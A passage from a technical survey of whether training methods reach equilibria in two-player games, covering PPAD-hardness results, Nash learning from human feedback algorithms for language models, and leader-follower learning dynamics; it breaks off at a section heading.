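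The full-rank assumption is much harder to satisfy. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible replies of 100 tokens, and no network has enough weights to adjust all their probabilities independently. The assumption could hold for a coarser description of the game, such as the probability of defending the correct answer on each training question, but only if the payoffs depended on those probabilities alone.

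Even then, plain gradients barely move a nearly deterministic policy, as in the flat region of the KL penalty. If a single weight set a debater's probability of honesty at 0.999, as in the one-weight version of matching pennies, the rescaling of Sakos and colleagues would have to multiply that weight's gradient by about a million.

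## Is there any training method that always finds an equilibrium?

Every convergence guarantee so far depends on some property of the game, such as monotonicity or a hidden version of it. To find out whether a better method could do without such assumptions, some researchers have studied how the players' strategies can evolve, regardless of how much computation each step takes. Others have studied how much computation any method needs to find an equilibrium. Their results are mostly negative, but they rule out less than they may seem to.

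### Limits on where play can go

In 2003, Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no rule in a class of uncoupled learning rules reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. A learning rule is uncoupled if each player adjusts its strategy without using the other's payoffs. Simultaneous gradient play is uncoupled because each player needs only the gradient of its own loss. An uncoupled player must respond to a given pair of strategies in the same way whatever the opponent's payoffs are, even though those payoffs help determine where the equilibrium is. This is not a limitation in zero-sum games, because each player can infer the opponent's payoffs by reversing the sign of its own.

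*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves an impossibility theorem for every rule that is continuous, deterministic and memoryless (the next strategies depend only on the current ones). The theorem holds even if the rule uses both players' payoffs. In the paper's example, each player has three actions, so the possible pairs of strategies fill a solid four-dimensional region. The Nash equilibria form a closed loop of six straight segments inside that region.

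Either some starting points never flow to this loop, or play can start very close to the loop and still move well away from it, even if it later returns. If neither were true, every starting point would flow to the loop, and points near the loop would stay near it. Because the region has no holes, a rubber band lying along the loop could shrink to a point inside the region, sweeping out a sheet. Over a long enough time, the dynamics would carry the whole sheet into a thin tube around the loop without tearing it, and the sheet's edge would still go once around the tube. This is impossible, because a band that goes around a tube can't shrink to a point without leaving the tube.

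The exact theorem, proved by Milionis and colleagues, is that in their game no rule has the Nash equilibria as its only *chain recurrent* points. A point is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return to it with arbitrarily small nudges along the way. In continuous play on $xy$, for example, every point is chain recurrent.

*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out that this requirement is stricter than reaching an equilibrium. A rule that picks one equilibrium in advance and moves straight towards it, slowing to a stop at any equilibrium on the way, reaches an equilibrium from every starting point in every game. But in the game with the loop, small nudges can move the players around the loop to the far side and then off it, after which they cross the middle again. The points in the middle are therefore chain recurrent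 without being equilibria.

Milionis and colleagues extend the theorem to approximate equilibria, at which each player could gain up to about 0.09 by changing strategy when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. This version covers a set of games with positive volume, so it doesn't depend on an exact numerical coincidence. But it still concerns the whole set of approximate equilibria, and doesn't rule out a rule that settles at one of them. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use randomness. Milionis and colleagues cite a 2006 rule of this kind that converges to approximate equilibria with probability 1.

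Letcher's 2020 result has a different cause. In his game, both gradients vanish at only one point, where each player's choice is worse for that player than any nearby alternative. He calls a method reasonable only if it avoids such points, so no reasonable method can converge in this game.

These theorems do not rule out a method that always reaches an equilibrium. But the straight-line rule has to find an equilibrium before its first step, and finding one may be intractable.

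### Problems with a solution that is hard to find

Computer scientists usually call a problem easy if some algorithm solves it in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and P is the class of these problems. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, although finding one may be hard.

The standard example is a huge network of one-way roads. Each junction has at most one road in and one road out, and a short program gives the neighbours of any junction. You start at a junction with a road out but none in, and must find another junction with only one road, either in or out. One must exist, because the route from your starting junction has to stop somewhere. But if each junction's label has 100 binary digits, there are about $10^{30}$ junctions, and following the route could take almost that many steps. PPAD consists of the problems that an efficient procedure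 can translate into this one.

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player matrix game is PPAD-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in PPAD. Most researchers believe that some problems in PPAD have no fast algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

For games between networks, the complexity results concern a weaker target than a Nash equilibrium. Let $x$ minimise and $y$ maximise a smooth function $f$, where each player has $d$ variables between 0 and 1. A pair is an *$\varepsilon$-approximate stationary point* if

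$$-\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_i'-x_i)\le\varepsilon,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i}(y_i'-y_i)\le\varepsilon$$

for every variable $i$ and all allowed values $x_i'$ and $y_i'$. Judging by the slope at the current point, neither player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing one variable. Such a point always exists. It corresponds to a place where projected gradient descent-ascent, which cuts off any step that would leave the allowed range, approximately comes to rest. The definition even accepts points where a player is at its own worst choice, so hardness here is a stronger result than hardness for local Nash or local minimax points.

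### From coupled constraints to the cube

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that finding these points is PPAD-hard if the players' constraints are coupled, meaning that one player's choice limits the other's. A simplified version of the idea uses the payoff $f(x,y)=(x-y)\cdot F(x)$, where $F$ assigns an arrow to each point. If the constraint keeps $x$ and $y$ close together, gradient steps move both players in nearly the same direction, $-F(x)$. Choosing $F$ can therefore make the pair follow almost any pattern of arrows, and finding a rest point of such a pattern is PPAD-hard. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem remains PPAD-hard even when $f$ is quadratic in $x$ and linear in $y$.

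That payoff would be tractable if each player could choose freely within its own range, so the difficulty came from the coupling. A GAN has no such coupling, since the generator's weights don't limit the discriminator's choice of weights. Without the constraint, the proof fails because the players have opposite goals, so if one tries to stay close, the other has a reason to move away.

In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that finding a stationary point is PPAD-hard even without coupling. Their game represents a logic circuit with feedback loops, and finding consistent values for such a circuit is PPAD-hard. Each wire has its own $x$ and $y$ variables and carries a 1 if they are far apart and a 0 if they are close. When a wire should carry a 1, the payoff gives the players a reason to move its $x$ and $y$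 apart. The payoff also encodes a second PPAD-hard problem, and in that case $x$ and $y$ can stay close only at a solution to it. Every stationary point therefore solves either the circuit or the second problem.

The main obstacle is interference from each wire's variables, which also affect the gates the wire feeds into. Bernasconi and Castiglioni give each wire $n$ copies of its variables and attach a different correction to each copy. The interference grows only with the logarithm of $n$, while the range of corrections grows with $n$, so for large $n$ some copies have nearly the right correction. The problem remains PPAD-hard when $1/\varepsilon$ and the smoothness of $f$ grow only polynomially with $d$, so unless P = PPAD, no algorithm can find these points in time polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

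Three months later, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved a result that doesn't depend on whether P and PPAD differ. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* considers algorithms that learn about $f$ only by measuring its value and gradient at chosen points. In the worst case, any such algorithm needs a number of measurements exponential in a power of $d$, even with unlimited computation between them. The result covers the gradient methods described earlier, including extragradient and optimistic steps.

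### Quadratic payoffs and single variables

The payoffs in these two proofs are complicated, but Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) show in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* that simple ones can also be hard. The problem is PPAD-hard for quadratic $f$ even if no variable is squared and each variable appears in at most three terms. The hard part is working out which variables end up at the limits of 0 or 1. Without those limits, you could find where the gradients vanish by solving linear equations, since the gradients of a quadratic are linear.

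The result also covers zero-sum games between two teams of two players, where teammates share a payoff but change their strategies separately. Two-player zero-sum matrix games are easy to solve, but adding one independent teammate to each side can make them hard. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) gives related results, including one for cubic payoffs that requires accuracy finer than $n^{-39}$, where $n$ measures the size of the problem.

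With one variable per player, an algorithm can reach moderate accuracy by checking a fine grid of points, but high accuracy is difficult. In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) ask whether the running time can grow only with the number of correct digits. They prove that any deterministic method that relies on measurements needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ of them, so each two extra digits of accuracy require ten times as many. They also prove that the problem is CLS-hard. CLS contains the PPAD problems that an algorithm can also attack by repeatedly improving a score, as gradient descent does with a loss. They don't prove PPAD-hardness for this case.

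The table compares these results with two easier problems, in which each player also chooses freely within its own range.

| Problem | Variables per player | Accuracy $\varepsilon$ | What researchers have proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising one smooth function | $d$ (one player) | Any | About $1/\varepsilon^2$ gradient measurements are enough |
| Min-max, nonconvex in $x$ and concave in $y$ | $d$ | Any | Time polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ is enough |
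| Min-max, any smooth $f$ | $d$ | Inverse polynomial in $d$ | PPAD-hard; exponentially many measurements |
| Min-max, quadratic $f$ | $d$ | Inverse polynomial in $d$ | PPAD-hard |
| Min-max, any smooth $f$ | 1 | Many digits | CLS-hard; at least about $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ deterministic measurements |

### The impossibility conjecture

The hardness of computing an equilibrium doesn't by itself rule out a learning rule that converges to one, because each step could be quick to compute while the number of steps is exponential. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that, unless P = PPAD, no efficiently computable rule converges to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point in every game, even if it can take exponentially many steps.

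They prove the conjecture for the straight-line rule. Its first step reveals a line that contains an equilibrium, and they give a fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium on a given line. If the first step were also fast to compute, one could solve a PPAD-hard problem quickly. They also show that if a convergent rule had an efficiently computable score that improved at every step until the rule reached an equilibrium, then PPAD would equal CLS, which most researchers doubt. Engineers are therefore unlikely to find a universal training method with such a score.

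A full proof of the conjecture may need new techniques. The usual approach would be to query a hypothetical convergent rule at a few points and use the answers to find an equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues show that, unless P = PPAD, any such strategy fails on some game. In that game, an adversary can answer every query with a tiny step of a standard rule, which the questioner could have computed unaided, and can still construct a convergent rule afterwards that fits all the answers. The conjecture is plausible mainly because decades of searching have produced no efficient rule that converges in every game.

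### Do worst cases matter for trained networks?

The hardness results show that, if P and PPAD differ, no efficient method finds an equilibrium in every game. They don't show that finding one is hard for any particular GAN or debate. In two-player zero-sum matrix games, linear programming finds an equilibrium quickly and optimistic gradient steps converge to one.

Two-player training may still work in practice despite these hardness results. Finding the global minimum of a nonconvex function is also intractable in the worst case, yet gradient descent regularly trains large networks to a low loss. The known hard games are also very artificial. The February 2026 proof uses at least $2^{64}$, or about $10^{19}$, copies of each wire's variables, and accuracy finer than $10^{-42}$, even for the smallest circuit. A tighter proof might need far less, but this one does not show that games the size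 of today's networks are hard.

Some trained networks do well at games in practice. Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability exactly in their experiments and found that ordinary policy gradients did at least as well as specialised algorithms. But the games they used are zero-sum and have a tractable structure underneath the network weights, so the results support relying on that structure more than being optimistic about networks in general.

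The precedent from minimisation is also weaker than it looks, because it concerns reaching a low loss rather than a nearly flat point. Reaching a low loss may take luck, but gradient descent is guaranteed to find a point with a small gradient with a reasonable amount of computation, even in high dimensions. In a game, finding even the counterpart of such a point can be intractable. Stopping minimisation early also usually leaves a model with a lower loss than it had at the start, while stopping a game early gives no such assurance.

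Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest that computational hardness is a more fundamental reason for the trouble people have had with GANs. The evidence for this is thin. The Dirac-GAN's equilibrium is obvious, so the difficulty of computing it can't explain why training fails to converge. But successful GANs don't show that equilibria are easy to find, since a GAN can produce good images without reaching one.

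It is therefore still plausible that many games between trained networks are tractable. But an argument for this has to rely on a specific property of the game, such as a hidden convex-concave structure, because smoothness alone guarantees much less for two players than for one.

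## Do language models trained on pairwise preferences reach the Nash equilibrium?

Suppose two language models each answer the same question, and a judge picks the answer it prefers. Like a single-reply debate before a frozen judge, this is a constant-sum matrix game in which each move is a whole answer. Linear programming could find the equilibrium if we could list every possible answer. It is an open question whether training a network reaches that equilibrium.

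### How pooled preferences become cyclic

Developers commonly train chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices to give each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, and the language model learns to write high-scoring answers. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))})$, so it ranks all answers in a single order.

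A group of people may have no such ranking. Suppose a third of them rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. This cycle is called Condorcet's paradox. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, cite evidence from as early as 1954 that pooled preferences can form such cycles.

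If everyone ranks the answers consistently, each majority in an even three-way cycle can be at most two thirds, because any ranking agrees with at most two of the three majorities. But people who see only two answers at a time may be inconsistent. If a tenth of them prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the rest divide equally into the three groups above, each answer beats the next by 70 to 30. No set of scores can represent this cycle. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts a tie in every comparison.

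### The preference game and its equilibrium

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback in 2023 to avoid relying on a score. Let $P$ be the matrix whose entries are the probabilities that people prefer one answer to another. Two copies of the model, with policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, compete under the payoff

$$\pi_1^\top P\pi_2-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

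which the first maximises and the second minimises. The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the model before this stage of training. Both players face the same problem, so a single policy can play both roles.

Without the penalty, an equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, note that social choice theorists have long called such a policy a maximal lottery. In the three-answer game, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. A model that always gives A has a duality gap of 0.4, because C beats it 70% of the time.

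The penalty moves this equilibrium. If the reference gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the penalised equilibrium at $\tau=0.1$ is about $(0.58, 0.08, 0.34)$. C beats that mixture 60% of the time, so the mixture's duality gap in the original game is 0.20. At $\tau=0.01$ the equilibrium is about $(0.34, 0.30, 0.37)$, and the gap falls to 0.016.

The equilibrium can also depend on very small differences in the data. Suppose that A still beats B and B still beats C by 70 to 30, but C beats A by only 51 to 49. The unpenalised equilibrium then splits almost evenly between A and C. If the true figure is 49 to 51, A beats both other answers, and the equilibrium is to give A every time. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) call this kind of problem "fragile consensus" and train against the worst preferences compatible with the data.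 Their convergence guarantee covers only the average policy.

Even the correct equilibrium may disappoint some users. If a slim majority prefers one answer to every alternative, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer. Cai and Zheng show that letting users choose among several samples from such a policy may barely help, because the samples are nearly identical.

### Why plain self-play circles

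The simplest way to train on this game is to raise the probability of answers that beat the model's current answers:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)},$$

where $P(y\succ\pi_t)$ is the probability that people prefer $y$ to an answer drawn from $\pi_t$. This is multiplicative weights with win rates as payoffs. When A is common, C wins most often and becomes more common. B then gains by beating C, and A by beating B.

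In continuous time, the logarithm of each probability changes at the rate $P(y\succ\pi)-\tfrac12$. In the three-answer game, the three rates always sum to zero, so the policy circles the equilibrium, as in matching pennies. Discrete steps make it drift outward. With $\eta=1$, one step takes $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ to about $(0.510, 0.282, 0.208)$. Near the equilibrium, the policy completes a circuit in about 55 steps and ends 44% farther from it.

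The same formula shows why the problem disappears when one score ranks all the answers. The top answer beats every other, so its $P(y\succ\pi)-\tfrac12$ stays positive until the policy gives only that answer. Its probability therefore keeps rising, even with discrete steps if they are small enough. The same is true when the other answers form a cycle, as long as one answer beats them all.

### Nash-MD and methods that average

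Let $\theta$ be the vector of the policy's log-probabilities, up to a constant. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, first moves the policy slightly towards the reference and then improves it against that mixture:

$$\bar\theta_t=(1-\eta\tau)\theta_t+\eta\tau\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}},\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\bar\theta_t+\eta P\bar\pi_t.$$

The first step shrinks old differences between the log-probabilities, which counteracts the outward drift. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium after $T$ steps is at most of order $(1-\eta\tau)^T+\eta/\tau$. The latest policy therefore approaches the equilibrium quickly but may stop short of it. A smaller step size lets it get closer but slows it down. Like the theorems for the other methods here, this one assumes that the policy has a separate parameter for every possible answer.

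Several methods from 2024 rely on averaging instead. In SPO, by Swamy and colleagues, an answer's reward is the share of the model's own answers that it beats, and a low-regret learner maximises this reward. SPPO, by Wu and colleagues, estimates win rates and fits the plain self-play update to them. Direct Nash optimisation, by Rosset and colleagues, targets the same update using a loss on pairs of answers. Low regret makes the average policy converge in all three. For SPO and SPPO, the average policy reaches a duality gap of $\delta$ in about $1/\delta^2$ rounds, but the latest policy can keep circling.

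INPO, by Zhang and colleagues, adds the KL penalty to the self-play update and fits it to pairs of answers without estimating each answer's win rate. Its last iterate is guaranteed to converge to the penalised equilibrium at a rate of $1/T$. However, Zhou and colleagues point out that the proof assumes the policy stays close to the reference throughout training, which nobody has verified.

INPO also has a problem unrelated to circling. It learns only about answers that the current model samples, but the duality gap depends on the best possible opponent. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a game in which INPO's gap stays above a fixed constant until the number of samples is of order $e^{1/(4\tau)}$. At $\tau=0.0025$, which they use in their experiments, this is about $10^{43}$ samples. This is a worst case, but it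 shows that INPO can fail to find a strong opponent when the penalty is weak. Their algorithm deliberately searches for such opponents and, in theory, does not need exponentially many samples.

### Magnetic preference optimisation

Magnetic preference optimisation (MPO), by Wang and colleagues, applies magnetic mirror descent with the win rates $P(y\succ\pi_t)$ as the action values. Each stage converges at a linear rate, after which MPO sets the reference policy to the learned policy, much as DeepNash did.

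In the example with a reference of $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ and $\tau=0.1$, the first stage ends at $(0.58, 0.08, 0.34)$ if solved exactly, the second at about $(0.31, 0.15, 0.55)$, and the third at about $(0.21, 0.28, 0.51)$. The most common answer changes from A to C, so the sequence still turns as it approaches the equilibrium. The duality gap falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and then rises to 0.12, although the KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks at every stage.

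Zhou and colleagues give no rate for MPO's convergence to the unpenalised equilibrium. Chen and colleagues later stated that MPO's last iterate reaches a gap of $\delta$ after about $1/\delta^2$ steps. Both groups note that each update requires solving an inner training problem, which a few gradient steps only approximate in practice.

### Extragradient preference optimisation

The method that Zhou and colleagues propose, EGPO, takes a trial step and then updates the original policy using win rates against the trial policy:

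$$\begin{aligned}\theta'_t&=(1-\eta\tau)\theta_t+\eta\tau\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\eta P\pi_t,\\ \theta_{t+1}&=(1-\eta\tau)\theta_t+\eta\tau\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\eta P\pi'_t.\end{aligned}$$

If the estimated win rates contain independent errors of variance about $\sigma^2$, and $n$ is the number of possible answers, the average KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium after $T$ steps is at most

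$$(1-\eta\tau)^T\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_0)+\frac{4\sigma^2\log(3n)}{\tau}.$$

With exact win rates, the second term vanishes and the last iterate converges linearly. With a uniform reference and a suitably weak penalty, the last iterate also reaches a duality gap of $\delta$ in the original game after on the order of $1/(\eta\delta)$ steps.

The step size must be at most $1/(\tau+2n+1)$. This is reasonable for three answers, but a language model has so many possible replies that the permitted step is effectively zero. The noise term is also large when the penalty is weak: it is about 8.8 with three answers, $\tau=0.01$ and typical errors of 0.1 in the win rates. The reference in the earlier example is only about 0.5 from the unpenalised equilibrium by the same measure, so the bound would still hold if training made the policy much worse.

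EGPO is easier to apply to a network than its predecessors because each half of the update is a single gradient step on a loss over pairs of answers. The gradient step matches the half-update exactly only if those pairs are drawn uniformly from all possible answers, most of which would be meaningless. Zhou and colleagues approximate uniform sampling by drawing answers from the current model at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common.

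### Optimistic multiplicative weights

Chen and colleagues drop the penalty and rely on the optimistic correction alone:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,(2P\pi_t-P\pi_{t-1}).$$

They prove that the last iterate converges to an unpenalised equilibrium at a linear rate after a burn-in period. They also simulate a cycle of three answers in which each answer always beats the next, starting with nearly all the probability on one answer. The simulation oscillates during the burn-in and then converges at the predicted rate. An earlier proof by Wei and colleagues required a unique equilibrium and gave a burn-in that could grow exponentially as the smallest equilibrium probability, $\varepsilon$, shrank. The new proof allows several equilibria and gives a burn-in that grows polynomially as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

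The linear rate is proportional to $\varepsilon^3$, so convergence can be very slow. If the equilibrium gives 1,000 answers equal probability, $\varepsilon^3$ is $10^{-9}$.

The theorem also requires an equilibrium policy that gives every possible answer a nonzero probability. Chen and colleagues call this assumption natural, but it fits language poorly. Any answer that an equilibrium policy sometimes gives must win exactly half of its comparisons against that policy, so if the possible answers include gibberish, it would have to win half the time too. The assumption is more plausible if the game covers only a short list of good answers.

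The three-answer game is small enough for us to compare the methods directly. The table shows how many steps it takes for a policy's distance from the equilibrium to halve or double when the policy is already close to it. We use $\eta=1$, exact win rates and a uniform reference.

| Method | $\tau=0.1$ | $\tau=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play (no penalty) | Doubles in 105 | Doubles in 105 |
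| Exact INPO update | Halves in 7 | Doubles in 123 |
| Nash-MD | Halves in 7 | Doubles in 123 |
| MPO, with the reference held fixed | Halves in 8 | Doubles in 123 |
| EGPO | Halves in 6 | Halves in 91 |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights (no penalty) | Halves in 102 | Halves in 102 |

The choice of algorithm matters little unless the penalty is weak, in which case only the extragradient and optimistic corrections prevent divergence at this step size, and the other algorithms would need smaller steps. The uniform reference makes the strong penalty look better than it would with a real reference model, which would shift the equilibrium.

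### What the experiments measured

Zhou and colleagues measured duality gaps in simulated games with a limited set of answers. In the penalised game, EGPO's gap fell steadily at the predicted linear rate. EGPO's advantage was greatest with the weakest penalty, $\tau=0.01$.

In the language-model experiment, they trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, for ten epochs on prompts about safety. A second copy of Gemma, trained to compare answers, served as the judge. For each algorithm, they kept the two checkpoints that did best against the reference model. EGPO's checkpoints won about 77% of comparisons with the reference, Nash-MD's about 73%, and MPO's 70–72%. In direct comparisons, EGPO won 51–53% against MPO and 53–56% against Nash-MD.

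In the win rates that Zhou and colleagues published, all six algorithms and the reference fall in one consistent order. They argue that their judge is non-transitive because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but had a lower win rate against the reference than Nash-MD did. This isn't a cycle, since both algorithms beat the reference. Averaging over many prompts can produce this pattern even if a single score explains every preference.

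Selecting checkpoints also makes the results less informative about the last iterate. EGPO's two best checkpoints came from epochs 5 and 8, before the end of training. The published comparisons leave out matches between checkpoints of the same run, where circling would be easiest to see.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, independently tested the practical version of direct Nash optimisation. In each of three rounds, the model wrote five answers per prompt, GPT-4o rated them alongside its own answer, and the model trained on pairs with clearly different ratings. GPT-4o also judged the final evaluation, which adjusted win rates for answer length. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o's answers rose from 31.7% to 39.0%, 41.6% and 45.3% over the three rounds. Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%.

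These gains are weak evidence about whether training reaches the equilibrium. Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration once, in 2024, and acknowledge that they didn't test cyclic preferences or evaluate the average policy that the theorem covers. Much of the improvement also seems to come from imitating GPT-4o. In a separate set of runs, the full method gained about 12 points over the original Llama model, but only about 5 without GPT-4o's own answers.

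One of their results is compatible with circling. Each round normally replays some pairs from earlier rounds. In runs that began with supervised training, removing the replay lowered the final win rate from 44.9% to 35.0%. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a model without replay may return to behaviour that earlier rounds had penalised, but they measured only overall scores, so they couldn't check whether this happened.

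Nan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, and repeated every configuration three times. With default settings, INPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on a standard benchmark from 34.8% to 53.7%. With a step size eight times as large and a penalty a quarter as strong, the win rate fell to 30.2%, below that of the original model. Their exploratory method reached 58.3% at those settings. INPO's failure here probably wasn't circling caused by cyclic preferences, because the training feedback came from a reward model that gives each answer a score.

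Regularised self-play (RSPO), by Tang and colleagues, is another recent method in this family that combines self-play with a penalty.

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, avoid training. For each prompt, they draw 64 answers from a fixed model, compare every pair with a preference model, and solve the resulting matrix game by linear programming. On summarisation, this raised the win rate against the dataset's reference answers from 62.9% to 73.5%, roughly matching a model trained on preferences. A version that averages the strategies from repeated self-play scored 73.1%. Averaging is easy here because each strategy is a list of 64 probabilities.

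Their bound on the duality gap requires enough samples to cover even the least likely answer. If the preference model's typical error is 0.1, 64 samples meet the theorem's condition only when every possible answer has a probability of at least about 0.19. Their experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the method is useful than that it gets close to equilibrium.

All of these language-model results are win rates or benchmark scores. None measures the duality gap of a trained language model or shows one cycling. A high win rate against one opponent doesn't imply a small duality gap. In the three-answer game, a model that always gives C beats a baseline that gives A 70% of the time, but loses to a model that gives B 70% of the time.

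Steady improvement over earlier versions does not rule out circling either. Rosset and colleagues prove that each exact update of direct Nash optimisation wins at least half of its comparisons with the previous policy. If C beats A, B beats C and A beats B, a sequence that goes from A to C to B and back to A satisfies this condition at every step.

Researchers could partly test whether a model has reached equilibrium by sampling answers to a prompt, as Hosseini and colleagues do, and judging every pair. If some answer reliably beats answers sampled from the trained model, the model isn't at equilibrium. Comparing every pair of checkpoints from one run would show whether later versions lose to earlier ones.

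### Can three rounds get far enough to circle?

This theory may matter little in practice, because developers run a few rounds with a KL penalty and stop when the scores look good, long before a policy could complete a cycle. With $\eta=1$, three steps of the three-answer game rotate the policy by only about 20 degrees, with barely noticeable outward drift.

But a round of training can be a large step. The default settings that Nan and colleagues used for INPO correspond to $\eta\approx133$ and $\tau=0.0025$. If we apply the exact update at those values to the three-answer game, starting from the reference $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$, the first round puts almost all the probability on C, the second puts about 86% on B, the third puts almost all of it on B, and the fourth puts almost all of it on A. The penalty does little to prevent this because switching entirely to an answer that the reference gives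 10% of the time incurs a penalty of only $\tau\log10$, or about 0.006, while the win rate can rise by as much as 0.2.

Real training rounds probably fall well short of the exact update, since Nan and colleagues trained for only one pass over the data with a low learning rate. Most prompts may also have an answer that beats the others, or cycles too weak to matter. The objection is therefore plausible for current training, but whether it holds depends on how far each round moves the policy and how common strong cycles are. The number of rounds and the use of a KL penalty are not enough to determine this.

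If the sceptic is right, developers also can't rely on the equilibrium's guarantee. A run that stops before it can circle the equilibrium usually hasn't converged to it either, so its policy may still lose most of its comparisons against some opponent that nobody tested.

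## Does it matter which player learns first or faster?

Two language models competing on pairwise preferences have the same task, so neither needs to go first. A prover and a verifier have different tasks, and what they learn can depend on which commits to a strategy first. An engineer can't make a network commit, but can choose how fast each player learns, how long one stays frozen while the other trains, and whether a player's gradient accounts for the other's reaction.

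### The leader's gradient

Suppose a leader with weights $x$ and loss $L_1$ faces a follower with weights $y$ and loss $L_2$. If the leader moves by a small $\delta$, the follower's best nearby response is to move by $-(\nabla_{yy}L_2)^{-1}(\nabla_{yx}L_2)\,\delta$, as in the test for a local minimax point. Including this reaction gives the leader's total derivative:

$$\frac{dL_1}{dx}=\nabla_xL_1-(\nabla_{xy}L_2)(\nabla_{yy}L_2)^{-1}\nabla_yL_1.$$

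The first term is the plain gradient, which treats the follower as fixed. The second term accounts for the follower's reaction. In a zero-sum game, the second term is zero when the follower's response is optimal, because $\nabla_yL_1=-\nabla_yL_2=0$. The leader can therefore use its plain gradient if the follower learns fast enough to keep its response optimal. In a general-sum game, the second term usually remains.

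For a follower with a million weights, $\nabla_{yy}L_2$ has $10^{12}$ entries, and Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) call the exact update intractable for large followers in *Neural Interactive Proofs*. Engineers can use less computation by giving the follower a higher learning rate, as some GAN training does, or by letting it take several steps for each of the leader's. Both methods keep the follower near its best response, but the leader still uses only the first term of the exact update. In a general-sum game, training can then settle only where that term is zero, which is a condition for a Nash equilibrium but not for a Stackelberg equilibrium.

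A third shortcut approximates the second term by replacing the inverse matrix with the follower's learning rate. The resulting rule, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), is closely related to simulating one follower step, as unrolled GANs do. Hammond and Adam-Day note that LOLA may fail to converge, and that blending it with an older rule called LookAhead restores local convergence to stable points.

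### What a slow leader guarantees

Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, study zero-sum games whose payoff $f(x,y)$ is smooth but not necessarily convex in the leader's $x$, and concave in the follower's $y$. Let $\Phi(x)=\max_yf(x,y)$ be the leader's loss when the follower plays a best response. They prove that with suitably unequal step sizes, simultaneous play finds a point where the gradient of $\Phi$ has norm at most $\varepsilon$. The difficulty in the proof is that the follower never quite reaches its best response, so the leader's gradient is always slightly wrong.

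If $f$ is strongly concave in $y$, the number of gradient computations is of order $\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\kappa$ is a condition number that grows as the follower's curvature weakens. If $f$ is only concave, $\Phi$ can have kinks, and the bound, now for a smoothed version of $\Phi$, rises to order $1/\varepsilon^6$. Halving $\varepsilon$ then takes up to 64 times as many computations, or up to 256 times as many with noisy gradients. Letting the follower take many steps per leader step gives nearly the same bounds, though more complex nested methods need only about $1/\varepsilon^3$ computations.

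The guarantee covers only the leader's weights, at a randomly chosen step of the run rather than the last one. Lin, Jin and Jordan argue that the leader's weights are often what an engineer wants. For example, someone training a classifier to withstand adversarial noise needs the classifier, not the noise. But a neural-network follower rarely has a loss of the required shape, so the theorem doesn't cover a GAN's discriminator or a language-model prover.

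A follower that learns too slowly can also make a good point unstable. In the earlier game $-\tfrac12x^2+2xy-\tfrac32y^2$, the origin is the leader's best local choice, but training converges to it only if $y$ learns more than a third as fast as $x$.

For general-sum games, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, study a leader that follows the total derivative. In Hammond and Adam-Day's summary of this line of work, play converges locally, with high probability, to the neighbourhood of a local Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader's learning rate has to become vanishingly small relative to the follower's. (A missing bracket in the summary's formula reverses the sign of the second term.)

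### When the prover leads

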